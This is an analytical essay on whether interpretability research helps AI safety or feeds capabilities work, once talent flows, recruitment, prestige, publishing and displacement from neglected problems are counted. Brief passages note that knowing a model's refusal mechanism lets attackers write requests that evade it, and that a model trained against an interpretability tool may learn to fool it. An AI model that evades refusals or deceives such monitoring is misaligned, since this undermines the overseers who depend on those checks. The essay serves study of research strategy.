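# How talent flows and field-building affect the net impact of interpretability research

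## What an estimate of interpretability's impact leaves out

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training process adjusts repeatedly until the outputs improve. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Nobody writes down the rules the finished network follows, and for the most part nobody knows them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies which parts of the network compute what, and how those parts combine to produce an output.

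Some of this work studies networks one neuron at a time. Neurons are the simple units that make up a network. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and many researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata argues that they misread it and that the neuron detects pointed things. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This example illustrates the method that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes in three steps: break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. It is unclear how far this method will go. Cammarata calls his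 essay a working hypothesis, and Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that labels for single neurons will add up to a complete picture, since a neuron may do something different in combination with others.

Interpretability researchers work in AI laboratories (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), universities, nonprofits and a few specialist companies. Sharkey and colleagues' review had 29 authors, who came from all four. Researchers also move between employers. Cammarata began interpreting neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability methods, and one of the review's authors joined Anthropic after finishing his part of it. In November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for at least $5 billion (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of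 Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*).

### Why the same understanding serves two purposes

Safety work is research and engineering aimed mainly at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), control (limiting the damage if it does not), evaluation (testing for dangerous abilities and behaviour) and interpretability research motivated by safety. Capabilities work is research and engineering aimed mainly at making AI systems more capable, for instance by improving the network's architecture or its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset.

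Both definitions depend on what the researcher is trying to do, but anyone who reads a finding about how a network works can use it for a different purpose.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a developer who trains a model on text in which it does basic maths while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate, because ordinary training picks up everything the text teaches. Goodfire splits the change that the text would make to the model into components with plain-language labels, so that the developer can keep "maths" and leave out "pirate". (Deleting the pirate component outright fails because the model learns the same thing another way, so the company uses subtler algorithms.) The same technique is an alignment method if the unwanted component is "deceives users", and a capabilities method if the aim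 is to teach the model maths from fewer examples. Goodfire expects the approach to bring both benefits, more learning from less data and better-aligned training. The company also says that it is not trying to build a general superintelligence, which may well be true, but its intentions do not bind others who use the technique.

Developers already use interpretability for both purposes. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a language model back to individual training examples, then tested fixes that kept the model's broader gains in ability. Two months later OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire's researchers analyse its models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives the purpose as "debugging and alignment" and the main audience as OpenAI's own researchers. It is hard to see how debugging a training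 run could help only safety.

Interpretability research has a positive net impact if it improves safety more than it harms it by speeding up capabilities work. Barez and colleagues call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use", but they are mostly concerned with a separate harm, which is that the techniques can help attackers. Someone who knows which mechanism makes a model refuse dangerous requests can write requests that do not trigger it.

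### Direct and second-order effects

The direct effects of interpretability research come from people using its findings and methods, for safety or for capabilities. Most assessments consider only these effects. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that interpretability should be judged partly by what its explanations enable people to do, which is a direct effect. The largest laboratory teams also seem to be moving toward direct effects. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at a full account of how networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work within about 18 months. The team wants to catch misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, and to find the causes of incidents after they happen.

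The second-order effects of interpretability research are its effects on the supply of people, reputation, tools and jobs, apart from any use of its findings. Much of this is field-building, which means increasing the number, skill or standing of people working on a problem.

The most obvious omission is interpretability's effect on people. Interpretability draws some researchers into safety work, and some of them later leave for capabilities work with whatever they have learned. The skills carry over in both directions. A participant in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* wonders whether interpretability might be good practice for neighbouring work even if it does little for safety itself. The post *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* reports a more pessimistic view from its commenters, that interpretability trains people for normal machine-learning jobs.

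Interpretability can add to the safety field's reputation among scientists, funders and officials, but the effect may be small. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that he and his colleagues were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal, though he also thought successes were mounting fast.

Tools are the software, trained components and teaching materials that interpretability researchers release. For example, Barez and colleagues published code notebooks that reproduce key results so that readers can learn by running them.

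Finally, interpretability affects which jobs laboratories open and whom they hire for them. Commenters on the rocket post also suggested that laboratories find interpretability easy to judge with the skills they already have. If so, a good interpretability project may earn a junior researcher a job offer that equally good work on another safety problem would not.

It is easy to overlook what researchers do with the rest of their careers when estimating interpretability's impact. Barez and colleagues, for example, sort the risks of mechanistic interpretability into false confidence, failure in deployment, exploitation by attackers, and the diversion of resources from other research. None of these categories covers researchers' later careers.

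### An invented career

Ruth, a hypothetical physics graduate with no background in AI, spends one year on an interpretability project, two years on a lab's safety team, and then three years in the same lab's pretraining group. Each step contributes differently to the net impact of interpretability research.

| Step | Direct effects | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|
| One year on an interpretability project; she publishes a method for detecting a model's hidden goals | Whatever others do with the method, for safety or capabilities | People: one more person in safety work. Tools: her code. Reputation: a little, if scientists outside safety respect the paper |
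| Two years on a laboratory's safety team, which hired her because of the project | The team uses her method in an audit, an examination of a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour | Hiring: the project decided who got the post. People: two more years of safety work |
| Three years in pretraining | Any interpretability findings she uses to improve training | People: safety loses a trained researcher, and capabilities work gains one |

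An assessment of only her published method would count one useful audit and perhaps a few uses by capabilities researchers. It would leave out six years of her work, including three spent making models more capable.

But adding up the six years as they stand would also be wrong, because Ruth would have done *something* with them anyway. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the interpretability research, programme or job in question, and interpretability's effect is the difference between that and what did happen. Since she actually spent three years on safety and three on capabilities, her career can come out four ways:

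| What Ruth would have done without interpretability | Difference in safety years | Difference in capabilities years |
|---|---|---|
| Six years of software work outside AI | +3 | +3 |
| Six years of capabilities work | +3 | −3 |
| Six years of other safety work, such as evaluation | −3 | +3 |
| Three years of other safety work, then three in pretraining | 0 | 0 |

Her actual career is the same in every row. If she would otherwise have gone straight into capabilities work, interpretability added three years of safety work and delayed her move to pretraining, both of which are good. If she would otherwise have spent all six years on evaluation, safety lost three years of her work and capabilities gained them. If she would otherwise have stayed outside AI, the answer depends on how many added capabilities researchers would do enough harm to cancel the benefit of one added safety researcher.

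The last two rows are cases of displacement, where interpretability drew her from other safety work instead of from outside safety. Displacement need not be bad. In the bottom row, she spends the same number of years on safety either way, so the net effect depends on whether three years of interpretability and related work did more for safety than three years of evaluation would have. Barez and colleagues recommend much the same comparison for money. Before a large investment in mechanistic interpretability, they think investors should estimate how much safety it adds relative to other uses of the same resources. One commenter on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, called the field the clear best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, but thought people were probably already overweighting it, given how many junior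 researchers' projects were about it.

The same test applies to the jobs. Perhaps the safety team would have hired someone nearly as good as Ruth, in which case her two years there added only the difference between their work, plus whatever the other candidate did instead. The pretraining group could also have found someone else. The argument that the laboratory would have filled the post anyway applies to both jobs, so an optimist can't use it to discount only her move to pretraining, nor a pessimist to discount only her safety job. The discounts may differ, since good candidates may be scarcer for one post than the other, but showing that takes evidence.

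It is also much easier to learn where people went than where they would have gone otherwise. Alumni data, such as those published by MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior researchers with AI safety mentors, can show where people went. Learning what they would have done instead requires a further question, and the answer is partly a guess.

### Counting each effect once

When an estimate covers people and tools as well as findings, it is easy to count the same benefit twice, usually with tools. An auditor's use of a tool to find a hidden goal in a model is a direct effect. The tool has a second-order effect if it also makes the field easier to enter or the next experiment quicker to run. For example, *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods on several hundred small models with known decision rules, uses a base model chosen partly because two existing sets of interpretability tools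 already worked with it. The time this saved belongs under tools. But it would be double counting to record a successful audit as a direct effect and then credit the tool again, under second-order effects, with "enabling audits".

The problem is subtler with people. Much of Ruth's value to a safety team comes from the audits she carries out, so someone who adds the value of those audits to the value of her two years counts the audits twice.

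The problem gets worse when a person and a tool add more together than they would separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit is worth 10 units when Ruth does it with her published method and 4 when she does it without. The person the laboratory would have hired in her place would manage 6 with the method and 3 without it. If interpretability supplied both Ruth and the method, it deserves credit for the difference between 10 and 3, which is 7. But removing only the method loses 6, removing only Ruth loses 4, and adding those losses gives 10. Removing them one after the other gives the correct total, because the audit falls from 10 to 4 without the method, then from 4 to 3 without Ruth as well. Removing Ruth first would change how the credit is divided between them but not the total.

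People who agree on which effects to count can still disagree about the net impact, and most take one of three views. Some think interpretability builds the safety field by bringing in people, respect and tools that safety work would otherwise have lacked. Others think it feeds capabilities work, because many of those people, much of that prestige and most of those tools end up serving laboratories whose main business is making models more capable. A third group thinks the indirect effects are too uncertain, or too close to cancelling out, to decide the matter, and that people should judge interpretability mainly by the direct effects of its findings.

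## The case that interpretability builds the safety field

Some people think interpretability attracts researchers and respect more easily than other safety research does. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* quotes one of them, Raymond D, who likes that interpretability gives people a non-technical story about how alignment affects their lives and how researchers can make progress on it. Raymond D thinks "no other approach to alignment is anywhere near as good for this". The post rejects most other arguments for interpretability but ranks outreach as the best one so far.

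### How a newcomer gets in

Ruth, the invented physics graduate, needs a first AI research project that she can finish, and interpretability offers such projects. For example, the well-known paper *Interpretability in the Wild* traced how GPT-2 small, a small language model, comes to prefer the name "Mary" to "John" at one point in a sentence. Ruth can pick another behaviour of the same model and copy the method. Much of safety research offers few projects like this. Working out whether a future system would let its developers switch it off, for instance, gives her no obvious first task.

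She also finds out quickly when she is wrong. If she thinks a particular component produces the behaviour, she can disable it, rerun the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. She can do this cheaply on a small model that someone else has trained, so the work is within a university department's budget. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that AI developers use), according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which is far more than a department could afford.

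Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, was already making this case in 2019. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) reported why Olah thought machine-learning researchers might switch to interpretability. They could stay relevant without much computing power, many easy results were left to find, and the work fitted traditional scientific virtues better than ordinary machine learning did. Olah replied that the post described his views pretty accurately.

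Ruth will want a job afterwards, so the work also has to help her get one. Universities mostly hired and promoted machine-learning researchers for conference papers that set a new record on a benchmark, a standard test of performance, and explaining an existing model doesn't set records. Olah therefore founded Distill, an academic journal for explanations and visualisations, which he hoped would work as an "adapter" between the two kinds of research. This only partly solved the problem. In a later review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan thought interpretability still took too much effort for the academic reward, compared with other things an enterprising researcher could do.

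Students seem to have solved some of this problem themselves, because they wanted to work on interpretability and needed supervisors. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper in which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explain why academics who study language models took up interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

Finally, Ruth doesn't have to believe that AI might kill everyone. Saphra compared academics' old wariness of alignment to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Safety researchers know about this problem. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews published by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, the mistakes respondents named included insularity, too much reliance on theoretical argument, and putting people off with weird or extreme views. Interpretability has an ordinary scientific motive, which a scientist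 can share without having an opinion about catastrophe. Potts, who works at Stanford, thinks that saying AI doesn't need scientific theories is like epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics.

There is good evidence that interpretability attracts people, but much less that it attracts them from outside safety. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* reports that in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an advanced course in technical safety, were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as the same organiser's hackathons on other topics. But the ARENA students had already signed up for a safety course, so interpretability seems to have drawn them away from other safety topics more than it brought them into the field. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, described mechanistic interpretability as growing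 from perhaps a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years, but that growth doesn't show what those people would have done otherwise.

Interpretability's role as an easy way into safety may also matter less than it used to. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold over three years, according to Transformer, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities. If people would enter safety anyway, interpretability deserves less credit for those who enter through it.

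Old interpretability results still work as an introduction to the safety field, so outreach doesn't necessarily require more research. The critical post's author uses interpretability in classes and outreach, and already has enough material for ten hours of teaching. More recruits also don't help much if there is nowhere for them to go. The same post describes people who apply to MATS's popular interpretability projects, get rejected and lose motivation.

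### Publishing as movement building

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, later the chief executive of the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, and the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan discussed whether interpretability researchers should publish findings that might also help capabilities work. One reason they gave for publishing was that it is "a form of movement building". If interpretability regularly appears at machine-learning conferences, people outside alignment notice that the field exists, and some get interested. Publishing also helps employers notice unknown researchers and makes safety organisations look more legitimate to funders. Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability was especially suited to academic venues because it is less speculative than other safety work and overlaps with established fields.

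But a wider audience usually cares less about safety. A private document reaches a few trusted colleagues, a LessWrong post reaches more people, many of whom care about alignment, and a conference paper reaches a large, mixed audience. Hobbhahn and Chan thought most of the direct safety benefit came from a fairly small group of researchers working on similar problems, whom an author can often reach without a conference. The extra readers are therefore mainly useful as recruits or for the author's career.

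Hobbhahn and Chan wanted authors to first show a few trusted people any findings with high potential to advance AI capabilities, and to publish the rest widely. This limits movement building less than it may seem, since they considered a beginner's typical project very low risk. Finding one more circuit (a group of components that together perform a task) rarely helps anyone build a better model.

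One commenter preferred to recruit through workshops, where the organisers choose whom to invite. That would give capabilities researchers fewer ideas, and it probably works well for people already close to safety, but it works less well for a physicist whom no organiser has heard of. Another commenter had found that experienced academics thought the aims of mechanistic interpretability were too ambitious. This commenter hoped that published results would change their minds, which a workshop invitation probably wouldn't do.

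In the same discussion, Nanda wanted mechanistic interpretability to be "a large and thriving field", with serious effort from academics and others outside the alignment community. He accepted that some of these people would be excited about advancing capabilities, which made "do no harm" an unrealistic standard. But he wanted the field to prize understanding and the ability to steer models, and said he would feel "pretty sad" if pushing hard to make models better were the high-status thing to do. He put shaping these values ahead of decisions about individual papers, partly because he thought indirect effects on capabilities were too hard to track. Critics expect prestige from capabilities researchers to pull the field's culture towards improving models instead.

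### Recruiting academics who would publish anyway

Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, argued instead in that discussion that many people who can do interpretability can also do capabilities work, and "one way or another they're going to publish". His colleagues were already writing many papers for machine-learning conferences that LessWrong readers might call capabilities work. He expected that any he persuaded to work on interpretability would do so because it was interesting or likely to be high status, and would drift towards dual-use topics. He still thought this would be progress, and favoured recruiting academics and their students aggressively.

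For those colleagues, I find no obvious hole in the argument.

 

Suppose a colleague's usual paper adds 3 units to capabilities and nothing to safety, while an interpretability paper would add 2 to capabilities and 1 to safety. Writing the interpretability paper instead would mean one less unit for capabilities and one more for safety. The switch would do harm only if the interpretability paper added more to capabilities than the usual paper, and by enough to outweigh its safety benefit, as a rare foundational insight might.

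But the argument doesn't cover everyone Murfet wants to recruit. His examples of academics already moving into the field include his own mathematics students and the students of the physicist Max Tegmark. Without the move, a mathematics student might have proved theorems and added nothing to capabilities. With the same numbers, her interpretability paper adds 1 to safety and 2 to capabilities, which is good only if one unit of safety outweighs two units of capabilities.

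The recruits Olah favours raise the same problem. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes his plan to draw in neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already know how to study circuits in brains and cells and could experiment far more easily on a neural network. They might be excellent at interpretability, but they would probably otherwise have stayed out of AI altogether.

Some academics did join. Murfet himself co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' review, though the author list doesn't show which of the academics on it would otherwise have written capabilities papers.

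### Changing what machine-learning researchers expect

Interpretability could also help safety by changing how researchers who never join the safety field think about their models. Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, labelled two of his 19 arguments for the research "cultural shift". In the first, machine-learning researchers understand their models better, and so learn how models fail and how to prevent those failures. In the second, they come to *expect* such understanding, and so notice how little of it they have. Nanda illustrated this with an analogy from Olah, in which someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not see what could go wrong with a bigger bridge. Once they have watched an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done the analysis.

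The second argument requires less progress in interpretability than the first. If researchers understand even a few parts of a model well, their ignorance of the rest may become embarrassing. A separate entry on the list, "norm setting", extends this idea to companies. If interpreting models gets easier, people may expect a company to check what its system is doing before deploying it.

When members of Nanda's discussion group rated all 19 arguments, the two about cultural shifts came 14th and 16th, though Nanda warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously. Evidence for or against feared failures came fourth. Nanda thought that real examples of such failures would make it easier to convince sceptics and perhaps get more people working on them. That would also build the field, but only if researchers find such examples.

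In another comment, Murfet said he thought interpretability had already found something of this kind in induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Many smart outsiders doubt that AI safety is urgent because they doubt that current systems reason at all, and he considered induction heads real evidence of something resembling reasoning. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* gives a similar example, Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello that turned out to represent the state of the board internally. The result is handy for technical outreach, although the author wonders why playing Othello well wasn't convincing enough.

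Olah wanted a bigger change, in which researchers improve models by understanding them instead of by trial and error. He conceded that this would probably speed up capabilities, but he thought that would happen only if understanding turned out to be the better way to build models, in which case the field would also become more careful. In the comments on Hubinger's post, a user called Raemon raised another possibility, that partial understanding is enough to build very powerful systems but not enough to align them. Hubinger doubted that powerful AI needed such understanding, since evolution had produced general intelligence without any. He thought interpretability would make it more likely that the fastest route to powerful AI was also a safer one. This only partly answers Raemon's worry, because reaching powerful AI sooner leaves less time for other safety work.

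So far the culture has changed only a little. Goodfire's attempt to choose what a model learns is close to what Olah had in mind, but Potts found that many researchers still dismiss interpretability. Newcomers cause some of the irritation. Transformer reports complaints from academics in language processing that mechanistic interpretability trainees don't engage with mainstream venues and keep reinventing existing methods. If trainees ignore the machine learning literature, they will find it hard to change the field's habits.

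Nanda's own priorities have also changed. In 2023 he judged research largely by what it taught him about models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how his team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for work that it can test on today's models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends "proxy tasks", such as uncovering the hidden goal of a model that researchers have trained to have one. The new approach keeps the quick feedback that attracts beginners, but they may find it harder to copy if the interesting problems are in models much larger than GPT-2 small.

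### Whether newcomers' motives matter

A field that people can enter without caring about safety will attract some people who don't care about it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has complained that by the end of a MATS programme half the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". A participant in two MATS cohorts thought this was somewhat true, but also that most participants were very concerned about the risk. Neither measured this carefully, and MATS covers much more than interpretability, though another commenter recalled that between a third and a half of the projects in one earlier cohort were on mechanistic interpretability. This commenter was glad that MATS had moved away from the subject, because the programme had been sending strong engineers into it who lacked the skills to judge how useful it was.

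The reply is that people can do useful safety work without being motivated by fear of extinction. Someone who builds good software for alignment researchers helps them whatever her motive, and curiosity or pride in the work may be enough to make her do it well. On this view, senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so they mostly need skilled help.

Habryka's side reasonably answers that curious people who take pride in difficult engineering can find plenty of it in capabilities work, usually for more money. A mentor can check whether a participant's software works, but has no say over which job the participant takes next year. The person defending mixed motives eventually accepted part of this, agreeing that mentors who care mainly about finishing a project may neglect what participants do later. Since MATS has far more applicants than places, it could probably select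 for both skill and concern about safety without giving up much of either.

Interpretability as a whole can't select people like that, because anyone can download a small model, follow a published method and join in. That openness is also what makes the field good at recruiting. Outside the fellowships, the field has to rely on the culture that Nanda wanted, in which people who care mostly about status still earn it by understanding models. Murfet noticed that his own plan would weaken this kind of influence, because if he recruited large numbers of academics, the LessWrong community's norms would have less effect on what they published.

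## The case that interpretability feeds capabilities work

Some critics see interpretability's success at recruiting as part of the problem, because anyone can join the field and later take what they have learned into capabilities work.

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, by the pseudonymous writer Plex, compares interpretability research to the space race, which took up 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. Plex attributes the high spending to its military value, since landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Plex thinks something similar explains why interpretability has come to dominate alignment research. Looking inside a network can show an AI company where its model is inefficient, which gives the company a commercial reason to encourage the work. The researchers, like the Apollo scientists, can tell themselves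 they are working for a nobler purpose.

Commenters disputed the history. One pointed out that less than half of Apollo's budget went on launch vehicles and a similar amount on spacecraft, which are of little use for delivering bombs. They added that NASA tended to adapt military rockets, not the other way round, and guessed that Apollo helped the military mainly by giving the same staff and contractors steadier work and sharing their overheads. Another thought the US mostly wanted Apollo to impress neutral countries. If they are right, Apollo is a good example of second-order effects, since it supported a workforce and a reputation, but it doesn't show much about civilian findings with a military use.

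Critics can make much of their case against interpretability without claiming that its findings have ever improved a model. They make four separate arguments: that interpretability trains people for capabilities jobs, that its researchers seek respect from capabilities researchers, that it takes people away from neglected safety problems, and that its researchers should keep their more powerful findings private.

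### Training for the other job

In the comments on plex's post, Habryka argued that mechanistic interpretability is the kind of alignment research that best prepares people to be ordinary machine-learning engineers. Ruth spent her year on interpretability running models, writing code to record what happened inside them, and working out why her experiments failed. A pretraining group can use all of those skills. If she had spent the year on a theory of how future AI systems might form goals, she would have had much less to offer such a group.

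Habryka was "quite confident" that a non-trivial fraction of young alignment researchers choose interpretability partly because it qualifies them for very well-paid jobs. He thought Anthropic and Google DeepMind like to sponsor junior interpretability projects because the projects fit their usual recruitment and the companies know how to judge the work. He also thought the companies expect people hired this way to be more likely to move to capabilities later.

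Another commenter distinguished two claims in Habryka's argument. The commenter found it plausible, even likely, that people learn skills in interpretability and later move to other jobs, including well-paid ones, but doubted that labs fund interpretability *in order to* produce such people. The commenter guessed that nobody at Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers in the hope that they will switch to other work, or supports Nanda's MATS projects for that reason.

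The sceptic allowed that this sort of thinking might subsidise Google DeepMind's safety team as a whole to some extent, and that it could well be an explicit motive for junior hiring on Anthropic's interpretability team. Habryka accepted that Nanda has unusual freedom, but still thought Google DeepMind would be much less happy to let its staff mentor newcomers if the resulting work earned less respect from machine-learning researchers or showed less engineering skill.

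The labs' motives matter less than the length of this exchange suggests. If Ruth moves to pretraining, safety research loses her whether or not anyone planned it. Knowing a lab's motives would help predict how hard it will try to move her, but its hiring records are better evidence than guesses about what its managers think.

A commenter raised a more damaging objection, asking whether Habryka had reversed cause and effect. People with experience in machine-learning engineering may choose interpretability because it suits them. If an engineer could already have worked in pretraining, a year of interpretability didn't make them a capabilities researcher, and may even have delayed the move. Habryka's argument works best for people like Ruth, who arrived without engineering skills.

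The case also depends on how useful an interpretability researcher's knowledge is to someone building models. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post on publishing, one commenter said that anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence (a system that can do most intellectual work people can do) as fast as possible should want to hire Olah and other leading interpretability researchers. Another thought good engineers learn more from practical advice on debugging and software libraries. They discussed a bet on whether any of Olah's interpretability articles would be among the ten readings that good engineers recommend most often. The second commenter offered even money, but the first wanted odds of two to one.

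The skills may become more valuable, though. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* quotes Peter Barnett, who used to doubt that interpretability led to advances in capabilities, because most advances came from tinkering with designs and keeping what worked. A conversation with Habryka and others gave him a reason to reconsider. Tinkering gets more expensive as models grow, so capabilities researchers may start looking for ideas in interpretability. They would then have more reason to hire people who understand it.

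People can also drift towards capabilities work without changing jobs. The commenter who doubted Habryka's account of laboratory funding still thought that a decent number of safety researchers at AI companies respond to commercial incentives, sometimes without noticing. These researchers may reason that useful work gets more support, or that their employer's success is good for safety. Someone who reasons this way for long enough may end up doing capabilities work on a safety team, and wouldn't be included in a count of people who left safety.

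### Respect from capabilities researchers

In another comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, James Payor worried about the plan to make interpretability more prestigious. He thought whole classes of mechanistic interpretability work aim to explain network architectures in ways that would make them easier to improve. He called seeking prestige from capabilities researchers "drinking from a poisoned well". They will give the most prestige to the work that helps them most, so an interpretability researcher who wants their respect has a reason to study what makes training efficient rather than, say, what makes a model deceive people.

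Pressures inside laboratories could also change the field without anyone leaving it. Another commenter in that discussion guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help the company's capabilities work. Someone else replied that the team probably had almost complete freedom to choose its research, and that any influence came mostly through hiring and the company's culture. The response was that researchers also face a subtler pressure, because they want to excite their colleagues, who are most excited by work closely connected to improving capabilities. This pressure was described as substantial, though probably not the main one. These last two views overlap, since a company's culture includes what its researchers get excited about.

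Payor's argument depends on capabilities researchers admiring at least some interpretability work. The dismissive reactions Potts described suggest that many of them don't admire most of it. But if they respect only a few topics, those topics may attract more people.

Payor and Nanda also disagreed about whom eye-catching papers attract. Nanda defended Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, an attempt to explain the mechanisms inside the standard kind of language model. He saw an obvious benefit in getting many researchers absorbed enough in the problem to produce excellent interpretability work relevant to alignment, which would be "huge if it works". Payor also thought the work was great but expected that publishing it had been harmful. He replied that the same papers inspire people to improve architectures, and gave the example of Hyena, a proposed replacement for attention, the part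 of a language model whose computation grows with the square of the length of the text.

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* quotes Hyena's designers as saying that tests drawn from mechanistic interpretability informed their work. This is some evidence that interpretability influenced an architecture, but little evidence that it drew anyone into capabilities work, because the designers would presumably have been designing architectures anyway. It is also unclear whether the influence mattered much. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan recalled that concern about a similar design, H3, had prompted his discussion with Hobbhahn, but he thought the H3 paper should hardly change anyone's view.

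*Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, gives an example closer to recruitment. Segerie suspects that Distill, the journal Olah founded, sped up capabilities by fascinating many people who were entering machine learning. He gives no figures, and readers of a machine-learning journal were probably interested in the field already.

Payor thought hype would help capabilities more than safety, because capabilities work has more people, more attention and stronger incentives, and because improving a network seems easier than understanding it. Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that so few people work on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing should be very good for *relative* progress.

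Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities, and that a famous paper brings 10 more people into interpretability and 90 into capabilities. Interpretability grows by 10% and capabilities by 0.9%. Payor can point out that nine in ten recruits went into capabilities, and his opponent can reply that interpretability grew proportionally faster. If what matters is whether safety catches up before AI becomes dangerous, the growth rates are probably the better guide, unless the 90 are unusually good or the 10 mostly repeat existing work.

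Payor, the commenter who wanted to recruit through workshops where organisers choose the guests, also suggested building a community of people who already care about alignment and want interesting problems to work on. Nanda had the impression that interpretability researchers take too *few* papers to conferences, though they might publish too many blog posts. The two were partly using "publish" differently. Payor explained that he mostly meant putting work on the internet and promoting it through a company's Twitter account. He also granted that not much had happened yet, good or bad.

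Nanda's safeguard against Payor's worry was a culture that values understanding over better scores. The recent turn to practical results may strain that culture. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers have to compete on measurable results with methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that beats those methods survives, whether or not it explains anything. The measures concern safety, so competing on them is very different from moving into capabilities work, but a researcher who enjoys raising scores can do so in either kind of job.

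Interpretability may also raise the standing of the laboratories. Segerie suspects that some safety research in big laboratories serves to legitimise their capabilities research, though he doesn't think this is specific to interpretability. His main complaint is that interpretability reinforces the idea that people must build dangerous AI first and align it afterwards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts from a related idea in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He considers the technology's progress unstoppable and writes that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". Richard Ngo, replying to Segerie, opposed arguments of this type in general because he thought people could use them against almost any useful work, on the grounds that it might encourage someone else to do something bad.

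### Neglected problems lose people

Segerie partly blames himself for the crowding into interpretability, saying he steered too many people towards it. He reports that all the students at the last three bootcamps held by EffiSciences, a group that teaches AI safety, arrived interested in the subject. He was drawn to it himself because he wanted to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning. He calls interpretability a honeypot because he thinks it attracts technical people very well when most of them would do more good elsewhere. He would prefer more of them to work on technical questions in regulation, tests for dangerous abilities, or ways to keep a model's written reasoning faithful enough to monitor.

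Plex also argues that the crowding continues because people copy those who are visibly doing well, and interpretability researchers have money, confidence and a growing group of colleagues. People who think alignment will take a lot of careful philosophy and mathematics have less of all three. Plex thinks this second group is closer to the real problem, which is what happens when AI systems far more capable than people pursue their own goals.

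A commenter on plex's post replied that interpretability is popular because people can make progress on it. The commenter thought commercial incentives explained only a small part of its popularity, and that its uselessness for capabilities so far might even have made it less popular. Interpretability offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, while most of the research that could help align much more capable systems offers neither and is, in the commenter's words, "utterly soul grinding to work on". Plex accepted that ease of progress was a large part of the explanation and could easily be the main one.

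OpenAI has explored buying Goodfire for billions of dollars, which seems to weaken the claim that labs wouldn't fund interpretability for profit. But companies can want the methods today without having made the field popular years ago, so tractability still seems the better explanation for its popularity.

That explanation doesn't answer the complaint about displacement, because if people choose interpretability for being easier, the harder problems still lose them. The commenter who gave the explanation agrees, and often compares the field to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there. Another commenter saw a "really dramatic misallocation of resources", and complained that designers of alignment schemes keep saying their schemes would work better with good interpretability tools, which makes more interpretability look like progress while few people work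 on a plan that would succeed.

How much safety research loses depends on whether these people would otherwise have done the harder work. If Ruth would have spent three months on the theory of AI goals, made no progress and gone back to physics, then the theory lost almost nothing when she chose interpretability. The serious losses come from people who would have persisted, who may be few but are the hardest to replace.

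The benefit of moving researchers out of interpretability also depends on how good the alternatives are. One commenter on Segerie's *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* objected that Segerie mostly asserted that his preferred projects were more valuable. Segerie had argued that interpretability could help capabilities, and that a model trained against an interpretability tool may learn to fool it. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that both criticisms seem to apply to any technique for building aligned models, so moving his interpretability colleagues to the next alignment project would gain nothing by Segerie's own standards. Shah thought Segerie really wanted a very long pause in AI progress, in which case he should have criticised alignment research in general.

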